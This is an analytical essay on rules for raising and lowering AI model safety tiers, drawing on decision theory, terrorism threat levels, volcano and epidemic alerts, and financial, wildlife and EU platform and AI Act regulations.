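Wald's test does not determine which tier applies while testing continues. Suppose the probability of danger was 5% before any testing. Evidence favouring danger by 20 to 1 would raise it to about 51%, so a regime that kept the model in the lower tier until then would move it up only once danger was more likely than not. With the costs used earlier, the higher tier was already the better choice at 5%. If the starting probability was 1%, the lower tier would be reasonable until the evidence favoured danger by about 5 to 1.

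A sensible interim rule is therefore to use whichever tier has the lower expected loss, with some allowance for switching. When this puts the model in the higher tier, reaching the 20-to-1 limit only confirms a decision the company has already made as a precaution, and the 95-to-1 limit determines when the model can leave that tier. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 similarly, but set no numerical limit for leaving.

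A limit of 95 to 1 may be stricter than the rule-writer's own estimates of loss justify. Starting from 5%, it requires the probability of danger to fall below 0.06% before the tier is lowered. The ten-period sum allows lowering at 2.4%, which takes evidence of only about 2 to 1. Somebody who picks a 1% error rate because it sounds prudent is implicitly treating under-protection as about 1,800 times as bad as over-protection. That ratio may be right for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but the rule-writer should choose it deliberately.

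The error rates also hold only for a single test that runs until it reaches a decision. If a company can start a new test after every refusal, a dangerous model with a 1% chance of passing each time has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. One way to prevent this is to carry all the old evidence into each new test.

### When lowering cannot be undone

A strict exit limit makes more sense if the regime cannot raise the tier again. Suppose a model has a 4% probability of being dangerous and a study will settle the question by next quarter. Over ten quarters, with Cu = 20, Co = 1 and no switching costs, the company has three choices:

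- It can relax the safeguards now and restore them if the study finds danger. The expected cost is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8.
- It can keep the safeguards until the study is finished, at an expected cost of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96.
- It can publish the model's weights now. Nobody can recall them, so a dangerous model does harm in all ten quarters and the expected cost is 0.04 × 20 × 10 = 8.

The probability of danger is the same in every case and below the original threshold of 4.8%. Relaxing the safeguards is slightly better than waiting for the study, but publishing the weights is far worse. Publishing is better than waiting only if the probability of danger is below 1/201, or about 0.5%.

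Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Pindyck, writing about competition law, argues that a firm that makes an irreversible investment loses the option to wait for better information, and that this loss is as real a cost as the purchase price. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, find that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) reports that even when a firm can resell its equipment for only slightly less than it paid, the costs that should guide its decisions are closer to those for a completely irreversible purchase than to those for a freely reversible one.

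Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the study takes five quarters instead of one, the threshold for publishing the weights rises from 0.5% to 2.4%, because waiting means a longer period of possible over-protection. If no study will ever settle the question, waiting only prolongs over-protection, and the threshold returns to 4.8%. This is a problem for strict exit rules on biological risks, where Anthropic's long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anyone who uses option value to justify a strict exit rule should be able to say what evidence they are waiting for.

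Raising a tier can also cause irreversible losses. A company doesn't get back the money it spends on building safeguards, and a researcher who abandons a project because a model refuses to help may never return to it. By McDonald and Siegel's reasoning, these losses are a reason to wait before raising a tier. They seem small compared with the release of a dangerous model's weights, but perhaps not compared with a temporary change to a classifier. So it would be a mistake to apply one strict exit rule to every safeguard. The very low threshold should apply to irreversible steps, while a company could relax a classifier on weaker evidence and continue to guard the weights.

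### Should two models with the same evidence sit in different tiers?

Suppose two companies have similar models, and testers estimate a 4% probability that each is dangerous. One model is in the higher tier because its estimate was 8% last year. The other is in the lower tier because its estimate has never been above 6%. If a model moves up only when its estimate rises above 7.1% and down only when it falls below 2.4%, both stay where they are. The first company pays for extra safeguards and its users get more refusals, although the second company's model is just as likely to be dangerous.

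This looks unfair to the first company and is hard to explain to the public, who might reasonably expect equal risks to get equal protection. Better drafting cannot remove the problem, because a rule based only on the current estimate would treat the two models alike but bring back the single threshold and the flipping between tiers. Anyone who wants hysteresis has to defend treating the two models differently.

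One defence is that the companies face different choices despite having the same evidence. The first would have to pay to move down and the second to move up, and each move would cost more than it saved. This is a good argument to the extent that the switching costs are real. *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* proves that the effect of a worker's starting job on his or her prospects disappears as these costs approach zero. The paper's bound on the remaining difference shrinks with the cube root of the cost, so some effect of history may persist even when moves are cheap.

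But this defence covers only future costs, so the money the first company has already spent on safeguards is no reason to keep them running. The defence is also weak if most of the switching cost comes from the regime's own paperwork, which the regime could reduce. For a new model that has never been in a tier, the only history that matters is what the company has already built. A company with working ASL-3 safeguards can extend them to its next model more cheaply than a competitor can build them from scratch.

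A second defence is that some hazards surface late. Perhaps the 8% estimate came from a worrying test result that later tests failed to reproduce, and the ability is still there for users to find. If so, the evidence about the two models differs, and the old result should raise the current estimate of the first model's probability of danger above 4%. Using the same result again to justify a lower exit threshold would count it twice. If the worry is instead that users will discover new abilities in any model over time, it applies equally to the model that was never raised, and supports a period of observation for both.

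Safeguards complicate the comparison, however. A year without incidents is weaker evidence of safety if strong classifiers were blocking dangerous requests throughout. Similarly, in Xia and Yao's model, the level of advertising changes how the firm's goodwill develops, so the firm can't judge the lower level just by watching what happens at the higher one. The first company may therefore need more evidence than a clean record, such as tests with the safeguards switched off. But this is again because its evidence is weaker, which a good estimate would take into account.

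The last defence is that a lower exit threshold discourages developers from repeating a test until they get a low score. If only the latest result counted, this could work even for a dangerous model. With a 10% chance of scoring low on each attempt, it would have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. But counting all five results also discourages this, and it treats any two models with the same full record alike.

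## What happened when governments ran public threat levels?

Some governments have for years published every change to their threat levels, up or down. Officials set terrorism levels largely by judgement. Volcano observatories have written waiting times into their alert schemes, and epidemic modellers have proposed one threshold for starting restrictions and a lower one for ending them.

### The American colour code

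President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Federal departments had to use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008). The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that when the level rose from yellow to orange, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recommended that agencies restrict some facilities and consider cancelling events.

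The official DHS chronology shows 16 changes of threat level, eight up and eight down. Zuckerman (2012), in *National Terrorism Threat Level*, counts 17, but the first of the chronology's 17 entries is the launch of the system at yellow. The level never fell to blue or green. It reached red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from the United Kingdom to the United States, after British officials foiled a plot to blow up airliners.

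| Date raised | Coverage | Days until lowered to yellow | Main reasons for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 | Anniversary of the attacks over, plots disrupted |
| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 | End of the Hajj period, counter-terrorism work |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | 30 | Review of intelligence |
| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 | Fewer warning signs, Memorial Day over |
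| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | 19 | Holidays over, threat diminished |
| 1 August 2004 | Financial sector in three areas | 101 | Permanent security measures in place |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | Long-term security measures in place |
| 10 August 2006 | All flights | Never | None |

(The dates follow the official chronology. Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) puts the lowering of April 2003 five days earlier.)

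All five nationwide alerts ended within 30 days. Most concerned a date or season, such as an anniversary or holiday. Once it had passed, DHS had a reason the public could understand for lowering the level.

The alerts for particular sectors followed a different pattern. DHS lowered the level for banks and for public transport because new security measures had become permanent, which left much of the protection in place. It reduced the red alert for British flights to orange after three days but kept the ban on liquids in hand luggage. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) confirms that the orange level for all flights was still in force more than four years later, and the chronology shows no further change before the whole system ended in 2011.

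DHS sometimes raised the level on little evidence. In March 2003 it had no new intelligence of a threat, but raised the level because the coming war in Iraq seemed likely to provoke attacks. It raised the level for public transport after the London bombings of July 2005, though it said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States.

At other times, senior officials gave alarming warnings but the level didn't change. In May 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced that al-Qaeda intended to hit the country hard within months. The homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, said there was nothing specific enough to justify a higher level. The previous year, Ridge had lowered the level less than three days after Ashcroft said there were no plans to do so. The Congressional Research Service blamed such contradictions for a loss of public confidence.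 A 2002 law had made DHS responsible for issuing public warnings, but other officials still issued their own.

The level did not change after August 2006. It stayed at yellow in September 2009, when federal agents arrested Najibullah Zazi over an alleged plot to build bombs. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, told The Christian Science Monitor that leaving it there was right because raising the level was a "blunt instrument" and too little was known about the plot to justify the measures that would follow. This fits the earlier result that switching costs delay increases as well as decreases.

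### "The escalators need to run both ways"

In 2009 DHS asked a task force that included mayors, governors, police chiefs and security experts to review the system. The group heard from both former heads of the department. According to its summary, reproduced in Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes*, members split evenly on whether to keep the colours but agreed that the threat level "more easily moves up than comes down" and that DHS found lowering it institutionally difficult.

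The summary doesn't explain this difficulty, but fear of blame is one likely cause. If an attack happens after an official lowers the level, people will remember who lowered it, whereas few will criticise an official for leaving an alert in place for another month.

The task force proposed making blue the normal level and cutting the number of levels from five to three. It also suggested a "forcing mechanism", under which a raised level would return to blue within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. After each alert, officials would tell the public what had happened to the threat.

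William Webster, who co-chaired the task force, described the principle in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), saying that those who wanted to keep a raised level had the burden of making the case for it. In the same discussion, a council member said he believed that New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been at "permanent orange" since 2001. Webster corrected him, saying that most of the country was at yellow and that orange applied to aviation. If a member of the department's own advisory council could be wrong about the level, the public was probably learning very little from it.

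Two of the five nationwide alerts would have met the 15-day limit. The other three lasted 19 to 30 days, so DHS would have had to justify keeping them. The limit would have mattered most for aviation, where DHS would have needed more than 110 consecutive 15-day extensions to keep flights at orange until 2011. Somebody would presumably have questioned the level during that time, though officials might also have started renewing it without thinking.

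### Alerts with an expiry date

In April 2011 DHS replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert: "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that each alert carried an expiry date, which the secretary could extend or bring forward. When no alert was in force, the new system had no standing level, like the old yellow, that officials would have to lower.

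For more than a year DHS issued no alerts at all, even after American forces killed Osama bin Laden, as Zuckerman points out. In December 2015 it added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that did not meet the threshold for an alert. (ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) explained the change to the officials who oversee drinking water.)

Bulletins also expire. The expiry dates made DHS act every few months, but for more than four years it always issued another bulletin. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* (2019) lists 11 bulletins and no alerts between December 2015 and March 2020. A new bulletin usually began on the day the old one ended, and no gap lasted more than about a day. In November 2016, DHS wrote that its basic assessment had not changed. From November 2017 to July 2019, it published five bulletins in a row with identical summaries.

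The January 2020 bulletin lapsed that March, and no advisory was in force in December 2020. DHS then resumed issuing bulletins. A June 2022 bulletin was the sixth since January 2021, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022).

More recently, the problem has been missing warnings. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, DHS issued a *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) about possible retaliation, which was due to expire on 22 September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, but DHS had issued no new bulletin by the next day. Charles Sowell, a former intelligence official, argued in HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) that the danger was at least as great as in 2025. According to a notice on the advisory website, nobody was actively managing the site because the department's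 funding had lapsed. According to ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026), a DHS spokesperson still spoke of "a heightened and increasingly complex terrorism threat environment" in September 2026.

Expiry dates did end some bulletins, but they did not reliably make officials reconsider, since DHS could renew a bulletin with the same few sentences. They also left the public dependent on a department that might be short of money or attention when a warning was due. The bulletins don't show whether an expiry date would end a burdensome measure, because a bulletin mostly asks people to be vigilant and nobody has much reason to oppose its renewal. When renewal is that easy, a measure with an end date can last indefinitely, as some emergency laws have.

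### The British levels

The United Kingdom has published its terrorism threat level since August 2006. There are five levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a body of intelligence analysts, sets the national level independently of ministers. The levels have no expiry date, but they are regularly reviewed, according to ProtectUK, a police advice service.

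JTAC has moved the main national level 18 times, nine up and nine down. This counts the level for international terrorism until July 2019 and the single national level that replaced it, but not the separate levels for Northern Ireland. The level has been critical four times, for two to four days each time, and then returned to severe, where it could stay much longer. It was severe from August 2014 until November 2019, apart from two short critical spells in 2017. Since then JTAC has raised it to severe in November 2020 and November 2021, and lowered it to substantial about three months later each time.

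The most recent rise, from substantial to severe, came on 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London. Jarvis (2026), in *UK National Threat Level*, told a parliamentary committee that JTAC had raised the level after completing a review. The government's announcement, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), attributed the change to both the attack and a threat that had been rising for some time. The level was still severe on 28 September 2026, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Update on RAF Fairford investigation* (2026).

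The British level may move more freely partly because sites can often leave their security unchanged when it does. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels* groups the five levels into three "response levels", which guide security at particular sites. Substantial and severe both call for a "heightened" response, so a site doesn't necessarily have to change anything when the national level moves between them. Ten of the 18 moves were between these two levels. The other eight were to or from critical, which calls for an "exceptional" response that no site could easily keep up for long.

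The airliner plot of August 2006 allows a rough comparison between Britain and the United States. Both countries went to their highest level on 10 August and came down one step on 13 August. Britain lowered its level again in July 2009, but the American level for flights never changed again. JTAC's independence can't fully explain this difference, because the British level covered the whole country, while the American one covered a single industry with permanent new security rules.

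Even with independence, the British level has never fallen below substantial, just as the American level never fell below yellow. Terrorism may have been that serious throughout. But if a scale's lowest levels are never used, people learn little from knowing that the current level is above them.

### Volcanoes and the lull before an eruption

When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed signs of unrest in 1991, Philippine and American scientists wrote an alert scheme with five levels. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, level 4 meant one was possible within 24 hours, and level 5 meant one was under way. The scientists raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June. The largest eruption followed on 15 June, after tens of thousands of people had left.

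*Fire and Mud*, a collection of studies of the eruption edited by Newhall and Punongbayan (1996), describes the scheme's rule for lowering an alert level. The level had to stay in force for a set time after the volcano's activity had dropped enough to justify a lower one. In industrial alarm systems, this is called an off-delay. The scientists wanted to keep residents from going home too early if the volcano went quiet before erupting.

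Pinatubo showed why a falling reading can mislead. Its output of sulphur dioxide rose about tenfold in the two weeks to 28 May, which suggested that fresh magma was near the surface. When the output then fell sharply, the scientists feared that the gas could no longer escape and that pressure was building inside. Galeras, a volcano in Colombia, showed few signs of unrest before it erupted in January 1993 and killed nine people in and around its crater, six of them scientists.

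A long run of low readings at a volcano may be accurate and still not mean that the danger has passed. This possibility is a stronger reason to wait before lowering the alert level than random noise is. More readings of the same kind won't settle the question, so observatories compare gas readings with earthquake activity and swelling of the ground.

Waiting to lower an alert can also be very expensive. In 1976, authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for several months, and the major eruption they feared never came. With a written off-delay, people at least know in advance what would have to happen, and for how long, before they can return.

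*An Analysis of the Issuance of Volcanic Alert Levels During Volcanic Crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts around the world from 1990 to 2013. Only 19% of the alert levels issued for episodes that ended in an eruption accurately reflected the hazard beforehand. The figure was about 30% for larger eruptions. The study shows that observatories often fail to raise an alert in time, but it doesn't measure whether waiting before lowering one saved lives. The case for these waits therefore rests mainly on what scientists know about volcanoes and on individual disasters.

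### Epidemic restrictions with two triggers

In March 2020 Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which simulated ways of controlling COVID-19 in Great Britain. One option switched restrictions on and off according to the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care each week. In the main illustration, restrictions began when that number reached 100 and ended when it fell to 50. Only the most disruptive measures, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities, switched on and off. Others, such as isolating people with symptoms at home, stayed in place throughout.

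In that simulation, the disruptive measures were in force about two-thirds of the time. The team also tried ending them at a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the number that triggered them. A lower exit number meant fewer deaths and longer periods of restriction, but the same overall share of time under them.

This sounds odd, but a short calculation explains it. Suppose weekly admissions grow at a steady rate g when life is normal and shrink at a steady rate d under restrictions. If restrictions start at U admissions and end at L, each restricted period lasts ln(U/L)/d and each normal period lasts ln(U/L)/g. The share of time under restrictions is therefore

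g / (g + d),

which doesn't depend on U or L. A share of two-thirds means that the epidemic grows twice as fast as it shrinks. The average number of weekly admissions over a cycle does depend on the triggers. It is (U − L)/ln(U/L), or about 72 for triggers of 100 and 50, and about 54 for triggers of 100 and 25. The wider gap cuts average admissions by a quarter and halves the number of switches.

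The calculation leaves out the weeks between infection and intensive care. People infected before restrictions begin keep arriving in hospital afterwards, so admissions rise well above 100 before they fall. The height of the peak depends on the upper trigger and the delay, which is why it did not depend on the exit number in the simulations either.

*Design of COVID-19 Staged Alert Systems* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the delay and describes the scheme that Austin, Texas, had used since May 2020. The city moved between stages of restriction according to the average number of new hospital admissions a day. By late 2020, an average of 50 triggered the strictest stage. The researchers simulated many possible epidemics and searched for the triggers that would keep strict measures as short as possible while making it very likely that intensive-care beds would not run out. They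 also tested rules from elsewhere. Some, including French thresholds based on intensive-care occupancy, imposed more restrictions than necessary or reacted too late. Hospital admissions gave earlier warning because patients generally enter hospital before they need intensive care.

Both studies treat switching back and forth as acceptable. Lifting the restrictions lets the epidemic grow again, so they expect another round and look for ways to make each round less harmful. A wide gap helps in an epidemic because restrictions reduce the number of infections. Safeguards around an AI model don't reduce the model's underlying ability, so a wider gap between AI tiers would not bring the same benefit.

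### Why some levels came down

Officials lowered threat levels fastest when they had raised them for something with a visible end. American nationwide alerts ended soon after the holiday or anniversary that prompted them, and Britain's critical level fell within days. Levels tended to last when officials had raised them for a general condition, such as the risk to aviation or the threat from people inspired online. Most concerns about an AI model's abilities are also about lasting conditions.

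The burden of changing a threat level also mattered, but it was sometimes small because safeguards hardly changed, as when Britain lowered its level from severe to substantial or DHS lowered the level for banks. A count of how often a tier has been lowered should therefore also record whether any safeguards were relaxed.

These cases provide less evidence about whether lowering a level was correct. If no attack follows, the threat may have been low, the police may have stopped a plot, or the terrorists may have chosen another time. Feedback is clearer for volcanoes and epidemics, but the epidemic results above come from simulations in which the public complied.

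AI developers also have different incentives. Nobody makes more money when a government lowers its terrorism level, and the official who lowers it risks blame, so public threat levels tend to stay high. An AI developer that sets its own tiers pays for the safeguards and loses customers to refusals, so it has a direct incentive to lower them. The 15-day rule put the burden on officials who wanted to keep an alert because officials were inclined to leave alerts in place. Applied to a developer's tier, the same rule would remove the safeguards whenever the developer did nothing.

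## Which laws and registers already make leaving a tier harder than entering it?

Banks, listed companies and online platforms save money when they leave a stricter legal tier, so their incentives resemble an AI developer's. The laws that govern them often make leaving harder than entering, though their methods and reasons differ. The main international register of threatened species also makes leaving harder, but its assessors mostly have to judge whether a recovery is real.

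### Five years to move a species down

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which sorts species into categories by their risk of extinction. Each category has numerical criteria, so a species with fewer than 250 mature individuals, for example, is endangered. Under IUCN (2024) guidelines, assessors move a species to a higher-risk category without delay, but move it to a lower one only when it has met none of the higher category's criteria for five years. The rule therefore has a long delay before a species can leave a category (an off-delay), but no gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving it (a deadband).

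COSEWIC, the committee that assesses wildlife in Canada, adapts the rule in its *Guidelines on transferring between status categories during a reassessment*. In the guidelines' example, a species now meets only a criterion for "threatened" but stays "endangered" because the rule's five years have not passed.

The wait doesn't apply to mistakes. If the classification was wrong, assessors can correct it immediately, but they should check the species against all the criteria again and must record the reason for the change. A similar exception would suit a model whose tier a company raised under the cannot-rule-out standard. If a better study then rules the danger out, the model resembles a misclassified species more than a recovering one. An exception for mistakes also gives people a reason to call every change a correction, so the full recheck is a sensible condition.

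A waiting period can last much longer than its drafters intended if assessments are rare. BGCI's *GTA Reassessment Guidelines* (2026), for tree assessors, recommends updating Red List assessments every 5–10 years. Suppose a species is assessed every ten years, and it stopped meeting the criteria for "endangered" four years before the latest assessment. Assessors can't lower its category yet, and by the next assessment it will have been in the wrong one for 14 years. COSEWIC says its five-year rule isn't meant to change the timing of reassessments, so the rule doesn't prompt an earlier one.

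The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, shows the risk of lowering a category too early. According to Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025), assessors moved it from endangered to lower risk in 1996. Its population soon fell by 90%, and by 2008 it was critically endangered. It recovered to near threatened in 2024, after conservationists had intervened again. The study behind the article suggests that conservation work had ended too soon. If so, waiting longer to lower the category might not have helped, because the population could have looked healthy for as long as the work continued. Assessors would have needed to consider how the population would fare without that work.

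Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* reports that moves to a lower category made up only 15% of the genuine changes in category between 2007 and 2024. The five-year rule probably explains little of this, since it delays such moves without preventing them. Most species whose status changed were getting closer to extinction.

### Two ways to deal with fluctuating values

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) categorizes listed companies partly by public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company with a float of at least $700 million can become a "large accelerated filer". It must then publish its reports sooner and pay an auditor to vouch for its financial controls. The company leaves the category only if its float is below $560 million on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments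 to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

The exit value is 80% of the $700 million entry value, so the rule has a deadband of $140 million. This doesn't necessarily make the rule cautious. If the extra duties should begin at $700 million, companies keep them for too long. If they should begin at $630 million, the midpoint of the deadband, the rule is equally slow to impose and remove them.

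In May 2026 the SEC proposed abandoning the deadband. *More Big News* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the entry value would rise to $2 billion and the exit value would also be $2 billion. The SEC would use the average share price over ten trading days instead of one day's price. To prevent flipping, it would require two years in a row above $2 billion to enter the category and two years in a row below $2 billion to leave.

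Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* gives two reasons for this design. Market volatility would change companies' status less often, and companies would have at least a year's notice of any change to plan for the administrative cost. Neither reason requires making a tier harder to leave than to enter, and the proposal would not do so.

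If a company's float were equally likely to be above or below the line each year, regardless of the year before, it would change status every six years on average instead of every two, according to the formula for alarm delays. Real share prices depend partly on the previous year's, so the benefit would be smaller for a company whose value drifts slowly across the line and back.

The proposal would also release companies that haven't changed. A company with a steady float of $1.5 billion is a large accelerated filer under the $700 million rule but would not be under the new one. This may be a good decision about what small investors need, but it results from raising the threshold and is unrelated to noise.

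US bank rules set a stricter size test for leaving a tier than for entering it. The Federal Register's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) created four categories for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, with Category I the strictest. A bank enters a category by size when its average assets over the four most recent quarters reach the relevant threshold, according to Lexaris' *12 CFR Part 252*. To drop out of Category IV, it must have assets below $100 billion in each of those four quarters, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, has the same kind of test for the $700 billion threshold in Category II.

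A bank whose assets over the past four quarters were $98 billion, $97 billion, $101 billion and $96 billion would not enter Category IV, because its average of $98 billion is below the $100 billion threshold. If it was already in Category IV, however, it would have to stay because of the one quarter at $101 billion. If a bank's assets had an even chance of exceeding the threshold each quarter, independently of the quarter before, it would take 30 quarters on average to get four in a row below it.

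Using an average can keep short-term fluctuations from pushing a bank into a higher category, but it also delays entry for a fast-growing bank. If a bank's assets are $80 billion, $90 billion, $105 billion and $120 billion in successive quarters, the average is $98.75 billion. Another quarter of growth would bring the bank into Category IV, two quarters after it first crossed the line. According to the eCFR, banks that change categories then have until the start of the second quarter after the change to comply. So a bank's category rises slowly under this rule and falls even more slowly. The capital surcharge on the largest banks works the other way, with increases taking effect more slowly than decreases.

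### A year below 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to very large online platforms and search engines. A service qualifies for designation if it averages at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). The European Commission ends the designation when the service has stayed below that number for an uninterrupted year. Services must publish a six-month average at least twice a year, so that year may be covered by only two or three published figures.

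Stripchat, a pornographic site, has left the top tier this way. The Commission designated it in 2023 and ended the designation in 2025, after Stripchat asked to leave and the Commission checked its user numbers, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*. The site kept its general duties, including the protection of minors, and Cyprus's broadcasting regulator became responsible for supervising it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*.

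Even after Stripchat left the tier, its operator asked EU judges to annul the original decision, Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The operator argued that new data showed the platform had too few users from the start. It went to court because the one-year rule, unlike the Red List, has no quick route for correcting a mistake.

The rule now covers an AI service. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. All three have until January 2027 to comply. This tier depends on audience size, so OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT with a much safer or more dangerous one without affecting the designation.

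### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is more relevant to AI risk tiers because it classifies the models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the same duties as other developers, and must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons as examples of such risks.

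A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Only developers whose models the European Commission has designated as equivalent can use the written procedure for leaving the tier. They must wait six months and then give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission's published version of Article 52, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to this procedure.

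The burden is on the developer. The Commission doesn't have to prove again that the model poses a systemic risk, and the designation stays in force if nobody acts. The Commission must take a request into account but "may decide to reassess", so a valid request doesn't guarantee a reassessment. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The article sets no wait if the Commission declines to reassess. Read literally, it allows the developer to submit another request the next day, though the developer would presumably need a better argument. The developer could probably also challenge a refusal in the EU's courts.

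It is less clear what would count as a new reason. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists considerations for designating a model, including its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. A developer can lose users or remove tools, but can't change the data used to train a finished model. Better test results might count as new even if the model had stayed the same. An argument that the Commission misread the original evidence probably wouldn't count, because that reason already existed when it made its decision.

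A developer might also argue that rivals have overtaken its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, treat "high-impact" as a level that will change as capabilities increase, so a model might fall below it without becoming any less able to cause harm. Removing such a model from the tier would be reasonable if the tier is meant to focus regulators' attention on the newest risks, but being overtaken is a weak reason to remove safeguards against harm the model can still cause.

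Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that notifies the Commission of a high-impact model can't avoid the tier by pointing to safeguards it has installed or plans to install. The guidelines apply this rule to classification at entry, but the reasoning also fits reassessment. If good safeguards were enough to leave the tier, a developer could leave and would then no longer have a duty to maintain them.

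### Models that enter through the compute threshold

The six-month procedure doesn't cover models that enter the tier automatically, which probably include most of the leading ones. Their developers can object when they notify the Commission, but they again bear the burden of proof. According to the guidelines, the Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. The duties apply while the Commission considers the objection.

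If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the tier, but the decision is provisional. The developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision without waiting six months. This asymmetry favours caution, because bad news about a model can take effect at any time.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, Article 52 gives the developer no later date on which to ask again. Waiting would not help either, because the total computation used to train a model never falls. Further training adds to it, and the guidelines treat everything the developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's life. The Commission can raise the threshold, and it has to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date, so it may find a way to remove old models. But the law sets no exit condition here comparable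 to spending a year below 45 million users.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using the reassessment procedure, or of any designation that would allow it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs developers to file requests through EU SEND, a secure document-sharing service. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal questions to developers to 24 August. If the Commission made no designations before its enforcement powers began, developers can request reassessment in February 2027 at the earliest.

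The Commission hasn't filled in the details either. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it will evaluate models and impose fines, including giving developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before it fines them. The regulation doesn't cover requests for reassessment.

### Which asymmetry suits which problem?

| Rule | Entering the higher tier | Leaving it | Main difference |
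|---|---|---|---|
| Red List | Meets a criterion, no delay | Meets none for five years | Time |
| SEC filer status, before the proposed change | Float of at least $700 million | Float below $560 million | Value |
| US bank Category IV | Four-quarter average of at least $100 billion | Below $100 billion in each of four quarters | Consistency of readings |
| Digital Services Act | Average of at least 45 million users | Below that for an uninterrupted year | Time |
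| AI Act designation | Commission's decision | New reasons after six months, if the Commission agrees to reassess | Burden of proof and time |

The SEC's proposal would handle noise by applying the same two-year test in both directions, so noise alone doesn't require an asymmetry. But two years would be far too long to wait before raising a dangerous AI model's tier, so caution is a reason for asymmetric rules. The Red List has such a rule, under which a species moves to a higher category at once and only the move down has to wait.

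The bank rule uses an average at entry, which reduces noise but delays the response. At exit it requires four low quarters, which is stricter than noise alone would require. An AI regime could copy the exit test and still raise a tier on a single strong reading.

Limiting the Commission's workload requires a different rule. The six-month wait keeps the Commission from having to study a new request every week, which would leave it less time for other models. The wait sets a minimum stay, but it isn't an off-delay, because the AI Act doesn't require a designated model to look safe throughout the six months. A platform, by contrast, has to stay below 45 million users for the whole year. A developer could receive alarming results for five months and file its request after one good result in the sixth. The Commission would have to notice the earlier results and give them proper weight.

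The six-month wait can also be too long. If the Commission designated a model because of a simple factual error, the extra duties during that time would protect nobody, and the developer's quickest remedy might still be a court case. A separate process for correcting errors would solve this without weakening the rule for models whose risk has supposedly fallen.

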